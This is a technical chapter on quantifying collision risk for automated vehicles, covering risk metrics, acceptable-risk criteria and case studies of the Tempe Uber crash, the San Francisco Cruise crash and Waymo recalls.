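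### Why such a number is not yet a risk

A brake threat number of 1.26 can describe collisions of very different severity. An ego vehicle travelling at 14 m/s with a pedestrian 20 m ahead brakes and hits them at 6.3 m/s. The number is the same at 7 m/s with the pedestrian 6.75 m ahead, where the impact speed is 3.2 m/s, and at 28 m/s with the pedestrian 66 m ahead, where the impact speed is 12.6 m/s. The metric also doesn't include the probability that the pedestrian is there.

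A risk estimate for a plan has to include both. If the prediction contains several possible futures, the expected harm is

R̂ = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

where *p* is the probability of each future and *s* is the severity of the harm in it.

### Calculating the probability of a collision

If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a formula gives the probability directly. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 1 m from the ego vehicle's path, and the standard error of their predicted position when the car arrives is 0.5 m. They enter the path if the prediction is wrong by at least two standard errors in that direction, which has a probability of 2.3%. The calculation takes almost no computing time, but it accounts only for small movements such as swaying or shuffling, not for a decision to cross.

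Monte Carlo simulation can include such decisions, but estimating the probability of a rare event precisely takes even more samples than finding one. If the true probability of a collision is 0.001, the software needs about 100,000 random futures to estimate it with a typical error of 10% of its value.

Wagner, Groh and colleagues, in *Using Time-to-React based on Naturalistic Traffic Object Behavior for Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, use a fixed grid of 100 combinations of acceleration and turning rate instead of random draws. They weight each combination by its probability, estimated from recordings of BMW drivers. In their example, the ego vehicle and another car are driving side by side at 14 m/s, and the other car has begun to turn towards the ego vehicle. In this situation, 86 of the 100 futures end in a collision within 3 s.

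Wagner and colleagues don't use that 86% as the risk, because the futures aren't equally probable and many leave time to avoid the collision. They weight each collision by how long the ego vehicle could wait before it has to brake, steer or accelerate to avoid it. A collision counts fully if this time is shorter than the system needs to respond, and not at all if it exceeds an upper limit. If the limits were 0.5 s and 2.5 s and the weight fell evenly between them, a collision with 1.5 s left would count half. The result is between 0 and 1, but they describe it as a threat level, not a collision probability, and it doesn't include severity.

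The method was designed for judging test drives afterwards, when computing time matters less. Its grid covers 99.73% of the expected accelerations, which probably leaves out an emergency stop by a driver who has been cruising steadily. A supervisor using the method would have to add that stop as a separate future with its own probability, as SINADRA does.

### From impact speed to harm

Injury curves convert the violence of a collision into a probability of death or injury. Westhofen and colleagues cite one by Joksch for collisions between two vehicles:

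probability of a death ≈ (Δ*v* / 31.74 m/s)⁴

Here Δ*v* is the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision. Because of the fourth power, doubling Δ*v* makes a death 16 times as likely.

In moment A with a brake fault, the ego vehicle hits the stationary car ahead at 6.6 m/s. If both cars weigh the same, each changes speed by 3.3 m/s, and the probability of a death is about 1 in 8,600. If the vehicle ahead weighs three times as much, the ego vehicle changes speed by 5 m/s and the probability rises to 1 in 1,700. So a model that rates harm in this way has to record the type of vehicle and its likely weight.

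If the probability of hard braking is 1%, the expected number of deaths for two equal cars is 0.01 / 8,600, or about 1 in 860,000. With a pedestrian near the crossing, the probability of hard braking rises to 7.5% and the expected number of deaths to about 1 in 115,000.

Joksch's curve doesn't apply to pedestrians because they aren't protected by a car. The Pedestrian Risk Index, one of the metrics in the review, represents severity as the square of the impact speed. In moment B, an impact speed of 6.3 m/s gives a severity of 40 m²/s². If the probability that someone steps out is 0.001, the expected harm is 0.001 × 40 = 0.040. At 12.8 m/s, the ego vehicle stops just in front of the pedestrian, so the expected harm is zero.

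The risk appears to fall to zero when the car slows down by 1.2 m/s only because the calculation assumes that the pedestrian appears exactly when the van's edge is 20 m away. They might also appear when it is 10 m away. The right-hand column of the table instead assumes that they are equally likely to appear in the car's path at any point during the last 20 m.

| Speed of the ego vehicle | Expected harm, pedestrian appears at 20 m | Expected harm, pedestrian appears anywhere in the last 20 m |
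|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | 0.040 | 0.145 |
| 12.8 m/s | 0 | 0.108 |
| 7.3 m/s | 0 | 0.016 |

In this version, slowing to 12.8 m/s cuts the risk by only about a quarter, while slowing to 7.3 m/s cuts it by nearly 90%. A slower car also takes longer to cover the 20 m, which gives somebody more time to step out. At 7.3 m/s, this extra time roughly doubles the expected harm to 0.030, still only a fifth of the value at 14 m/s.

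### What an average hides

Adding up the risks from several road users can count the same accident more than once. If five road users each have an independent 10% chance of colliding with the ego vehicle, the sum is 50%, but the chance of at least one collision is 41%. Wagner and colleagues avoid this by counting only the most urgent collision in each joint future. Taking the largest individual risk also avoids double counting, but it gives five equally dangerous road users the same risk as one.

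A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Hard braking in moment B lowers the risk for the pedestrian and raises it for the driver behind, but the total shows only the net change. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, quote a rule from the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving that prohibits offsetting victims against one another in unavoidable accidents. To check a car against this rule, engineers need a separate risk value for each person.

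Averaging can give a frequent small harm the same risk score as a rare large one. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 2 m/s, and another has a 0.1% chance of hitting one at 6.3 m/s. If severity is the square of the impact speed, the expected harm is about 0.04 for both, though most people would probably prefer the first plan.

*Conditional value at risk* is the average harm over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 0.1%, the first plan scores 4 and the second scores 40. But the result depends on the chosen share. Over the worst 1%, both plans score 4, because nine tenths of the second plan's worst 1% are harmless. Over the worst 5%, a common choice in finance, both score 0.8. If the chosen share is larger than every plan's probability of causing harm, conditional value at risk is the average harm over all outcomes multiplied by a constant, so it ranks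 plans in the same order as the average.

On the road, the share therefore has to be smaller than the probability of the accident. This makes the measure hard to estimate, because the worst 0.1% of 10,000 simulated futures is only ten futures. As the share shrinks towards zero, the measure approaches the worst outcome in the model, and the car becomes as cautious as one that guards against everything that could happen.

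### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers have long rated risk without calculating such numbers. In the hazard analysis that ISO 26262 prescribes, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, its *exposure* (how often the car is in the situation) and its controllability for the driver or other people. The three ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, with D the strictest. For a fault that could kill somebody in an everyday situation, the level is B if nearly every driver could easily control it and D if hardly any driver could.

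Exposure means something different at run time. During development, it depends partly on how much of its time a car spends driving past parked vans. In moment B the car is already beside one, so exposure depends only on how likely somebody is to step out.

Controllability changes more, because there is no driver to step in, though a pedestrian may still jump back or the driver of a car behind may still brake. Salem and colleagues assume in an example that nobody can avert the harm once the hazardous event occurs. This is cautious, and a lower value would need evidence. If engineers assumed that half of all pedestrians jump back in time, they would halve the estimated risk of every such encounter.

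The ego vehicle's emergency braking can take over part of the driver's role, as long as engineers count it only once. The impact speed of 6.3 m/s in moment B already accounts for full braking, so they can't lower the risk estimate again for the car's ability to brake.

Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 specifies neither the acceptable level of risk nor how much risk each required measure removes. That worked for driver assistance because a human driver could overrule the system and served as the reference for acceptable risk. Automated cars have no such reference, so Salem and colleagues want engineers to estimate probability and severity explicitly.

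### Estimating risk without predicting each collision

Some estimators don't calculate individual collisions. *ReSonAte* starts from a *bow-tie diagram*, in which threats on the left lead to a loss of control in the middle and then to consequences on the right. Barriers between them can stop an event from progressing. In its CARLA example, the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the way. The neural network that drives the car is the barrier before control is lost, and a radar-based emergency brake is the barrier between loss of control and a collision.

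The collision rate is the rate of threats multiplied by each barrier's probability of failure. For example, if the car meets two obstacles a minute, the network mishandles 5% of them and the emergency brake fails in 10% of those cases, the rate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01 collisions a minute. If blurred cameras and heavy rain on the radar raised the failure probabilities to 40% and 25%, the rate would be 0.2 collisions a minute, which gives an 18% chance of a collision within the next minute. The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently given the recorded conditions.

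The framework's developers tested it in 608 simulated runs with varying weather and camera faults. Its estimates fitted the collisions clearly better than a constant rate, even though the developers had calculated that rate from the same collisions. Estimates above one collision a minute were somewhat too high. The simulated car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute, so the test covers a range of risk that no car on a public road should reach.

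The risk calculation takes only 0.3 ms, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthen each processing cycle from 24 ms to about 220 ms, a large part of the ego vehicle's 500 ms reaction time. Severity remains fixed during the drive. In the CARLA example, the estimate depends on weather, faults and monitor readings, so it would be the same in moments A and B on the same afternoon. This makes it useful for deciding whether the car should drive at all in these conditions, but much less useful for choosing a speed beside the van.

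Feth and colleagues trained a network on scenes from a video game to give a value for each scene. With 1.5 s of headway as the boundary, it sorted 72.9% of the scenes correctly into critical and uncritical. But 72.3% of the scenes were critical, so labelling every scene critical would have done almost as well. The network missed 13% of the critical scenes and raised a false alarm in 65% of the uncritical ones, even though most of the scenes it sorted had been part of its training data.

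The scale of the risk value helps explain the result. It runs from 0 to 1, but a headway of 1.5 s scores only 0.033, and moment A, with its headway of 1.14 s, would score 0.044. The network's typical error on new scenes was about 0.12, more than ten times the difference between those scores. Another cause, according to Feth and colleagues, is that the nearest vehicle was often beside the car and outside the camera's view. They concluded in 2018 that the method was far from usable where safety depends on it.

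More recent work uses learned world models to recognise dangers that geometry doesn't capture, such as failing to yield to an ambulance. In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a large vision-language model to judge every tenth frame of simulated drives, then trained a small classifier to reproduce these judgements from a world model's latent state. In the car, the classifier runs ten times a second without the large model. The world model also predicts how this state will change over the next 50 steps, so the system can warn of a violation before it happens.

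The CARLA tests covered ambulances approaching from behind, roadworks and stopped school buses. When the test scenes resembled the training scenes, LSRE classified 89.5% of frames correctly and found 94.4% of the unsafe ones. GPT-5-mini, judging each frame itself, classified 94.1% correctly and found 90.4% of the unsafe ones. LSRE answered in 9 ms and GPT-5-mini in 2.9 s, although GPT-5-mini's time includes the delay of a cloud connection. With only ten training clips for each new variant, LSRE's accuracy fell to 81.3%.

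LSRE's warnings came on average 2.5 s before the moment that Cheng and colleagues marked as the start of the danger. In one school-bus clip, its score began to worsen as the car started a right turn, well before the marked moment at the end of the turn. The network may have predicted the danger, or it may only have learned that a right turn in these clips usually leads to a bus. The score has no physical unit. It indicates whether the car is likely to break a rule, but not how likely anyone is to be hurt, so it is not directly comparable with a limit on deaths per hour.

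### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Salem and colleagues quote EU Regulation 2022/1426, which leaves the choice of a limit such as R_max to the manufacturer. The manufacturer "shall define the acceptance criteria" for the risk that remains within the operational design domain, and must justify its case to the approval authority. Salem and colleagues see the choice of valid criteria as a matter for society to negotiate and leave it outside their framework. One criterion they discuss is the German ethics commission's *positive risk balance*, which requires automated driving to cause less harm than human driving.

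Salem and colleagues show how to apply the criterion with an invented fleet of 1,000 automated vans in Berlin that drive 22 hours a day. Each van nearly hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk three times a year, and one in 3,000 of these encounters is fatal. The fleet therefore causes one death a year, or one in about 8 million operating hours, which is a rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour. Human drivers caused one such death in six years while driving about 359 million hours a year, which gives a rate of 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰. The vans' rate is about 270 times as high, and they fail the criterion.

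The rate for human drivers is based on a single death, so the true rate could easily be five times as high, but the vans would still fail. A misprint in the paper matters more, because the printed mileage is a thousand times too small for 359 million hours, and anyone who used it would conclude that human drivers are more dangerous than the vans.

A supervisor needs a risk limit for the next few seconds rather than for a year of driving. Suppose the manufacturer accepts 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour from pedestrians stepping out, and the car passes 100 parked vans an hour. Dividing the limit equally allows 10⁻⁹ expected deaths per van. If a car passing at 14 m/s would hit a pedestrian at 6.3 m/s, and one in 100 pedestrians hit at that speed dies, the car may pass at 14 m/s only if the probability that somebody steps out is below 10⁻⁷.

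The probability of 0.001 in the example is 10,000 times that high. As an average for all parked vans it would be far too high, because the car would meet somebody stepping out every ten hours. It might be reasonable outside a school at closing time, where the car would have to slow down. To permit 14 m/s anywhere, the software needs reliable evidence about events with a probability of one in ten million, and engineers often don't have that evidence.

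An hourly average also lets many quiet hours on empty roads offset a large risk in one street. To prevent this, engineers can add a separate limit for each situation. ReSonAte sets a maximum acceptable rate for each class of severity, and the car stops when the estimated rate exceeds it.

### Acting on the estimate without flickering

The risk threshold should depend on the response it triggers, because that response can be dangerous too. Suppose the perception software reports a pedestrian 20 m ahead who may not exist. Assume that one pedestrian in ten dies if hit at 14 m/s, and one in 100 if hit at 6.3 m/s. If the pedestrian is real, braking hard enough to cut the impact speed from 14 to 6.3 m/s saves 0.09 lives on average. It may also cause the car 10 m behind to hit the ego vehicle with a speed difference of 6 m/s, which by Joksch's curve kills somebody in about 1 in 12,500 cases.

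A car that minimised only deaths would therefore brake hard whenever the pedestrian had more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. Nearly all of its emergency stops at that threshold would be unnecessary, and many would injure people in the car behind without killing them. Counting injuries as well as deaths would raise the threshold. The car could also slow gently at a low threshold and brake hard only at a higher one, since gentle braking does little harm if there turns out to be no pedestrian.

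The estimate also fluctuates from one cycle to the next. If R_max is 1 and five estimates in a row are 0.9, 1.1, 0.95, 1.05 and 0.9, a supervisor with a single threshold would start and stop braking twice within half a second. *Hysteresis* prevents this by using two thresholds. The supervisor intervenes when the estimate reaches 1 but hands back control only once the estimate has fallen below, for example, 0.6. It still intervenes as early as before, but the car sometimes drives cautiously for longer than necessary.

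LSRE uses two thresholds on its score and keeps the previous answer while the score is between them. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, this reduced the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. At ten frames a second, 0.98% is about 176 frames. If each false alarm lasted one second, there would be about one every 100 seconds, which might be tolerable for slowing gently but not for emergency braking. Cheng and colleagues measured how many unsafe frames LSRE detects without this smoothing, so their figures don't show how many real warnings the smoothing delays or suppresses.

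Averaging over time also steadies an estimate, but it delays every response. ReSonAte smoothed its collision rate over 20 values. If a car produced one value every 0.22 s and the risk suddenly jumped, the average would take 2.2 s to get halfway to the new level. At 14 m/s, the ego vehicle would travel about 30 m in that time, and the parked van in moment B was only 20 m ahead.

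## How an error in one part spreads to the others

A delay caused by averaging arises inside the risk assessment, but many other errors start earlier, in the situation description or prediction. The assessment then calculates correctly with the wrong input. For instance, if the description leaves out the hidden space in moment B, the assessment rates the road as empty.

The later parts can add general knowledge, such as that someone could be standing behind any parked van. But they can apply it only if the description includes the van and marks the space behind it as unseen.

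Even when the description is correct, the prediction can be wrong if its model leaves out the behaviour described. Suppose the description correctly records a pedestrian walking towards the road where there is no marked crossing, but the prediction model lets pedestrians cross only at marked crossings. The pedestrian then stays on the pavement in every predicted future, and a better camera would not correct the error.

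Prediction errors can also spread back to the description of the situation, because the tracking filter uses its own prediction to check the next measurement. If the car ahead in moment A crashes into a stationary queue and stops instantly, the gap 0.1 s later is 1.4 m shorter than the filter predicted. The standard errors of the prediction and the sensor, 0.4 m and 0.2 m, combine to 0.45 m, so the measurement is 3.1 standard errors from the prediction. A filter that rejects measurements more than three standard errors away would discard it.

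### Two errors that are harmless separately

Small errors can also combine. In moment A, the record puts the car ahead 16 m away, moving at 14 m/s, and the safe-distance formula requires a gap of 13.75 m. The table compares these values with what the true values may be.

| True situation | True minimum gap | True gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 13.75 m | 16 m | 2.25 m to spare |
| Car ahead drives only 13 m/s | 15.4 m | 16 m | 0.6 m to spare |
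| Gap is only 15 m | 13.75 m | 15 m | 1.25 m to spare |
| Both | 15.4 m | 15 m | 0.4 m too short |

The software calculates 13.75 m in all four cases and accepts the gap. In the last case, if the car ahead brakes as hard as the formula assumes it can, the ego vehicle can hit it at 2.3 m/s. That would only dent a bumper, but the effect of a speed error grows with speed. At 28 m/s, overestimating the other car's speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated gap 3.4 m too short, twice as much as at 14 m/s.

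A single cause can produce both the distance error and the speed error, so the two may coincide more often than independent errors would. Engineers who test the distance sensor and the speed estimate separately would approve both, because each error alone fits within the 2.25 m to spare. Suppose the sensor's reading drifts from correct to 1 m too long within a second, perhaps because the laser first reflects off the bumper of the car ahead and then off its rear window. The real gap shrinks from 16 m to 15 m in that second, but the reading stays at 16 m, so the tracker estimates that both cars are driving at 14 m/s.

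### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian without a history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test SUV from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 20 m/s, with an operator in the driver's seat. It struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reproduces what the software recorded:

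| Time before impact | Recorded class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stands still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stands still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stands still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
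| 1.5 s | Other | Stands still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors first detected the woman about 107 m ahead and kept detecting her until the crash. The error started in the description of the situation. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no known speed. She entered the left lane 3.9 s before the impact and was partly in the SUV's lane 2.4 s later. If the lane was about 3.5 m wide, she was walking at about 1.5 m/s. Even a few stored positions would have shown this steady sideways movement.

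The prediction then relied on assumptions about each class. It expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to follow that lane, and it treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Classifying her correctly would not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians a goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from their measured speed, and only while it kept classing them as pedestrians. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks during test drives.

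The software first recognised an emergency 1.2 s before the impact. Its design limited braking to 7 m/s² and the increase in braking to 5 m/s² each second, so the SUV needed about 42 m to stop. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking about 2.2 s before the impact, when the software still predicted that she would move along the next lane.

Even then the SUV did not brake at once. Uber's engineers had worried that errors in the description would cause false alarms and violent manoeuvres, so they had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second after any alarm, real or false. After that second, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in such cases the software was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gently. The SUV hit her at 17.4 m/s. With the faster brake build-up that Uber adopted later, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition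 would have reduced the impact speed to about 10 m/s.

The SUV also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which worked independently of Uber's software, much like a simple safety supervisor. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 4.5 m/s in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

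### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

In the San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023, the robotaxi's description of the situation was correct until the danger became acute. Cruise (2024), the robotaxi company involved, released the legal investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the partly redacted technical one it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines and drew engineering lessons.

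A Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left set off together at a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi had correctly classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her for over half a minute. About 4.8 s before the robotaxi itself hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them.

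According to Exponent, the software considered whether the Nissan's path or the woman's would conflict with the robotaxi's, but not what would happen if the Nissan and the woman collided. Neither path entered the robotaxi's lane, so the software did not predict that the Nissan could throw the woman into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same gap because it checks each road user separately against the ego vehicle.

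The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 s before the robotaxi did. Within a second of the first impact, the robotaxi was tracking her only intermittently. She landed in its lane, 6.6 m ahead, 0.78 s before the second impact. The robotaxi sent its first braking command only about half a second after she landed, in response to detecting occupied space ahead, and hit her at 8.3 m/s.

Exponent calculates that a braking command at the moment the pedestrian landed would just have avoided contact. It also concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the Nissan's earlier impact with her. These two findings are hard to reconcile. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was driving at 7.9 m/s, about 23 m from where it later struck her. The ego vehicle in our example would stop from that speed in about 9 m, including its reaction time.

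The worst error came after the impact, when the robotaxi's collision software recorded a side collision. The software had detected the impact but needed the objects' tracks to work out which side of the car had been hit. The woman was so close that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar. Only a raised leg was visible, bent outwards towards the next lane, so the tracking data placed her beside the car.

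Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to stop in the outermost lane after a less severe side collision like this one. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but the map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not treat the car's position as a valid place to stop. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 s after the impact, set off again 0.05 s later and dragged the woman about 6 m at up to 3.4 m/s.

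The robotaxi pulled over because its software had recorded a side collision with nobody under the car. Moving out of traffic would have been sensible if that had been correct. A camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The robotaxi eventually stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software registered as a loss of driving capability. Koopman writes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 m.

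The error that mattered was in a different attribute in each crash. In Tempe, the position was right but the class kept changing. In San Francisco, the class also kept changing, but this did not affect the decision to pull over, because Cruise's collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle like a pedestrian. The software chose the wrong manoeuvre because the position was wrong. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed, so checks for component failures would not have caught the problem.

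### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

More recent cases come from Waymo, which also runs robotaxis in the United States. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to remain stopped for a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended.

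The cars stopped at first, so the description must have contained the bus, and the software must have rated passing it as unacceptable. They then drove on while the bus was still signalling, so either the description lost the lights and the stop arm, or another rule outweighed them. The second explanation seems more likely, because the report's account of the defect also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles. A rule of that kind may have released the cars too early.

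Waymo's safety chief said the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if that figure is right, a low average crash rate doesn't rule out a systematic error in one kind of situation.

In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis because the software might slow down for standing water and then drive into it, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) traces the recall to 20 April, when an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded section on a road with a 40 mph (18 m/s) limit. If the cars slowed because of the water, the description contained some sign of it. The description may have lacked the water's depth, which distinguishes a puddle from a flood, or the assessment may have rated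 deep water as merely slippery. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted where or how the cars could operate while it worked on a permanent fix. This was a sensible stopgap because it keeps the cars away from situations the model can't yet handle.

Another recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 cars that might enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). The cars' behaviour doesn't show whether the zone was missing from the record or something else outweighed it. Both the flood report and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on the construction zones, leave the entry for the cause blank. Outsiders can therefore trace these errors far less precisely than those in Tempe and San Francisco.

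### Four repairs

Each part should pass on both its result and how uncertain that result is. In moment A the tracker's standard error is 0.18 m for the gap and, as assumed earlier, 0.5 m/s for the speed of the car ahead. An error of 1 m/s in that speed changes the necessary gap by about 1.75 m, so the speed contributes 0.88 m. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, they combine to a standard error of 0.89 m. The 2.25 m to spare is then 2.5 standard errors, and there is a 0.6% chance that the gap is really too short. If both errors always go in the same direction, the chance is 1.7%. An assessment that receives only "16 m" and "14 m/s" can't calculate either probability. If it also receives the standard errors, it can decide that the car should drop back by a metre, which would reduce the 0.6% to about 0.01%.

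The tracker should also keep an object's history when its class changes. Uber made this change after the Tempe crash, so that its software generated possible paths from the object's current class and all its previous positions. It also added crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classed the woman correctly 88 m ahead and started braking more than 4 s before the original impact. But keeping history can also cause errors. If a cyclist passes close to a parked car and the tracker confuses the two, it may assign the cyclist's speed to the car, which then appears to pull out.

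Hidden entities need to stay in the record. In San Francisco, the software last classed the woman correctly 0.3 s before the impact, when she was about 2.5 m in front of the car. The car came to rest two seconds later, and she could not have left the area unseen in that time. The lack of detections under the car was no evidence that she had gone, as with a pedestrian behind a van. A supervisor could therefore forbid any movement while a person last recorded close to the car is unaccounted for. Koopman argues that the robotaxi should at least have needed a remote assistant's approval before moving again.

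A rule like this will sometimes leave a car blocking a lane because of somebody who has already walked away. Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had already caused tension in San Francisco by obstructing traffic and emergency services. The delay seems clearly worth it when a car has just registered a collision. If the car has only lost track of a pedestrian at a busy kerb, it may be enough to wait briefly and check again with another sensor.

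Finally, an object without a class needs a default prediction. Assuming that it stands still is dangerous if it is moving. A better default assumes that it will keep moving as measured, and a cautious supervisor would add the area it could reach at the highest plausible speed. These predictions cause more false alarms, which Uber had introduced the one-second delay to reduce. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (11 m/s), compared with 45 mph before the crash. Its result is therefore weak evidence about faster roads, where the software has to react to objects much further away.

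### When every part adds a margin

Each part could add a safety margin to its own result instead of passing its uncertainty on. Each margin may be reasonable, but they add up. The table shows how the necessary gap in moment A grows if four teams each add a margin.

| Who adds the margin | What they assume | Necessary gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Best estimates | 13.75 m |
| Sensor team | The gap is 1 m shorter than measured | 14.75 m |
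| Tracking team | The car ahead is 1 m/s slower than estimated | 16.4 m |
| Prediction team | It can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | 18.6 m |
| Risk team | The car keeps another 2 m in reserve | 20.6 m |

The required gap is now about 50% longer, although no team has been especially cautious. If every car in a lane kept this gap at 14 m/s, the lane would carry about 2,010 cars an hour instead of 2,760. The teams may not notice, because each sees only its own margin.

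Some of this caution is unnecessary. Suppose the first two margins, 1 m and 1.7 m, are each large enough for 99% of cases. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a joint margin of √(1² + 1.7²) = 2.0 m also covers 99%. Adding the margins gives 2.7 m, which the combined error exceeds only about once in 1,400 cases. But if one drifting reflection causes both errors, they add up, and the full 2.7 m is necessary. Engineers can use a smaller total margin by adding it once at the end, but only if they know which errors share a cause.

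Margins are also a poor substitute for a missing part of the model. In Tempe, an extra metre at the side of the SUV's lane would have flagged the woman about 0.7 s earlier, at about the last moment the SUV could still have stopped. But a 1.8 m wide car in the middle of the next 3.5 m lane is only 0.85 m from the line, so the same margin would have flagged nearly every car the SUV passed.

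## Quantifying risk when knowledge is incomplete

The supervisor's rule compares an estimated risk with a threshold, and the calculation produces an estimate even when the evidence for its inputs is weak. For passing the van at 14 m/s in moment B, the expected harm was 0.040. The impact speed in that calculation follows from the car's braking, but the probability of 0.001 was an assumption that nobody has checked for any van.

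### Four gaps behind a risk estimate

Engineers usually distinguish *aleatory* uncertainty, or chance variation in the world, from *epistemic* uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more evidence could reduce. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add *ontological* uncertainty, which concerns relevant things missing from a model because nobody is aware of them. They illustrate the difference with a model of two planets that treats each planet as a point. If the planets are actually lumpy, the predicted orbits are slightly wrong, and better data about the planets' mass would improve them. If there is a third planet that nobody has noticed, no amount of data about the first two will correct the prediction.

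When estimating risk, it helps to divide lack of knowledge further into poorly known probabilities and wrongly built models, because the two need different remedies.

| Gap | Example | Effect on the risk estimate | Does more of the same data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Whether somebody steps out on this particular pass | The estimate can be right even though single passes end differently | No |
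| Poorly known probability | The probability may be 0.0001 or 0.01 | It may be wrong by a factor of 100 | Yes |
| Wrong model structure | The model treats people behind the van as independent of one another | It may be right on average and badly wrong in some situations | No, it only makes the average more precise |
| Hazard nobody thought of | In San Francisco, another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane | The hazard contributes nothing | Only if it happens and somebody notices |

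Chance variation is the least serious problem, but it makes an estimate hard to check. If the probability that a person steps out really is 0.001 and a fleet passes 1,000 such vans, the average would be one person. But there is a 37% chance that nobody steps out and a 26% chance that two or more people do.

If the probability could be anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.01, the expected harm lies between 0.004 and 0.4. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.05 would let the car pass at the low end of this range and intervene at the high end.

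Suppose a child runs out from behind the van while the car is still far away. A model with the wrong structure, which treats people as independent, still gives a probability of 0.001 that another person will run out. If a friend follows in one case out of ten, the true probability is 0.1, which is 100 times as high. Counting more vans would make the 0.001 more precise, but it would not show that one child running out makes another more likely.

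The hidden pedestrian in moment B belongs partly to the first gap and partly to the second. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) points out that a pedestrian either is or is not behind a vehicle, so a better view would settle the question. Whether a pedestrian who is there steps out is partly a matter of chance.

### Thirty thousand vans without an incident

Engineers can narrow the range for moment B by counting approaches. If somebody steps out with probability *p* on each approach, and the approaches are independent, the chance that nobody steps out in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. If nobody steps out in *n* approaches, engineers can therefore rule out any probability above about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is known as the *rule of three*. To rule out a probability above 0.0001, they need about 30,000 approaches in which nobody steps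 out, or 300 hours of driving if the car passes 100 parked vans an hour.

If one person steps out during the count, the number of approaches required rises to about 47,000. The count is likely to succeed only if the true probability is far below the limit. If the probability is exactly 0.0001, there is only a 5% chance that nobody steps out in 30,000 approaches. For a 90% chance, the probability has to be about 0.0000035 or lower.

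A large fleet could gather enough data for even the 10⁻⁷ limit from the earlier calculation of acceptable deaths per van. That takes 30 million approaches, which 1,000 cars would complete in about two weeks of nearly continuous driving. But the rule only works if all these approaches are comparable with the one the car is making now, and showing that is much harder than collecting enough approaches.

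Suppose 300 of the 30,000 approaches took place outside a school at closing time, where the probability that someone steps out is 0.003, or 30 times the limit. The chance that nobody steps out in any of those 300 approaches is still 41%. If nobody steps out in any of the 30,000, the engineers will conclude that the probability is below 0.0001, and the car will use that figure when it drives past the school.

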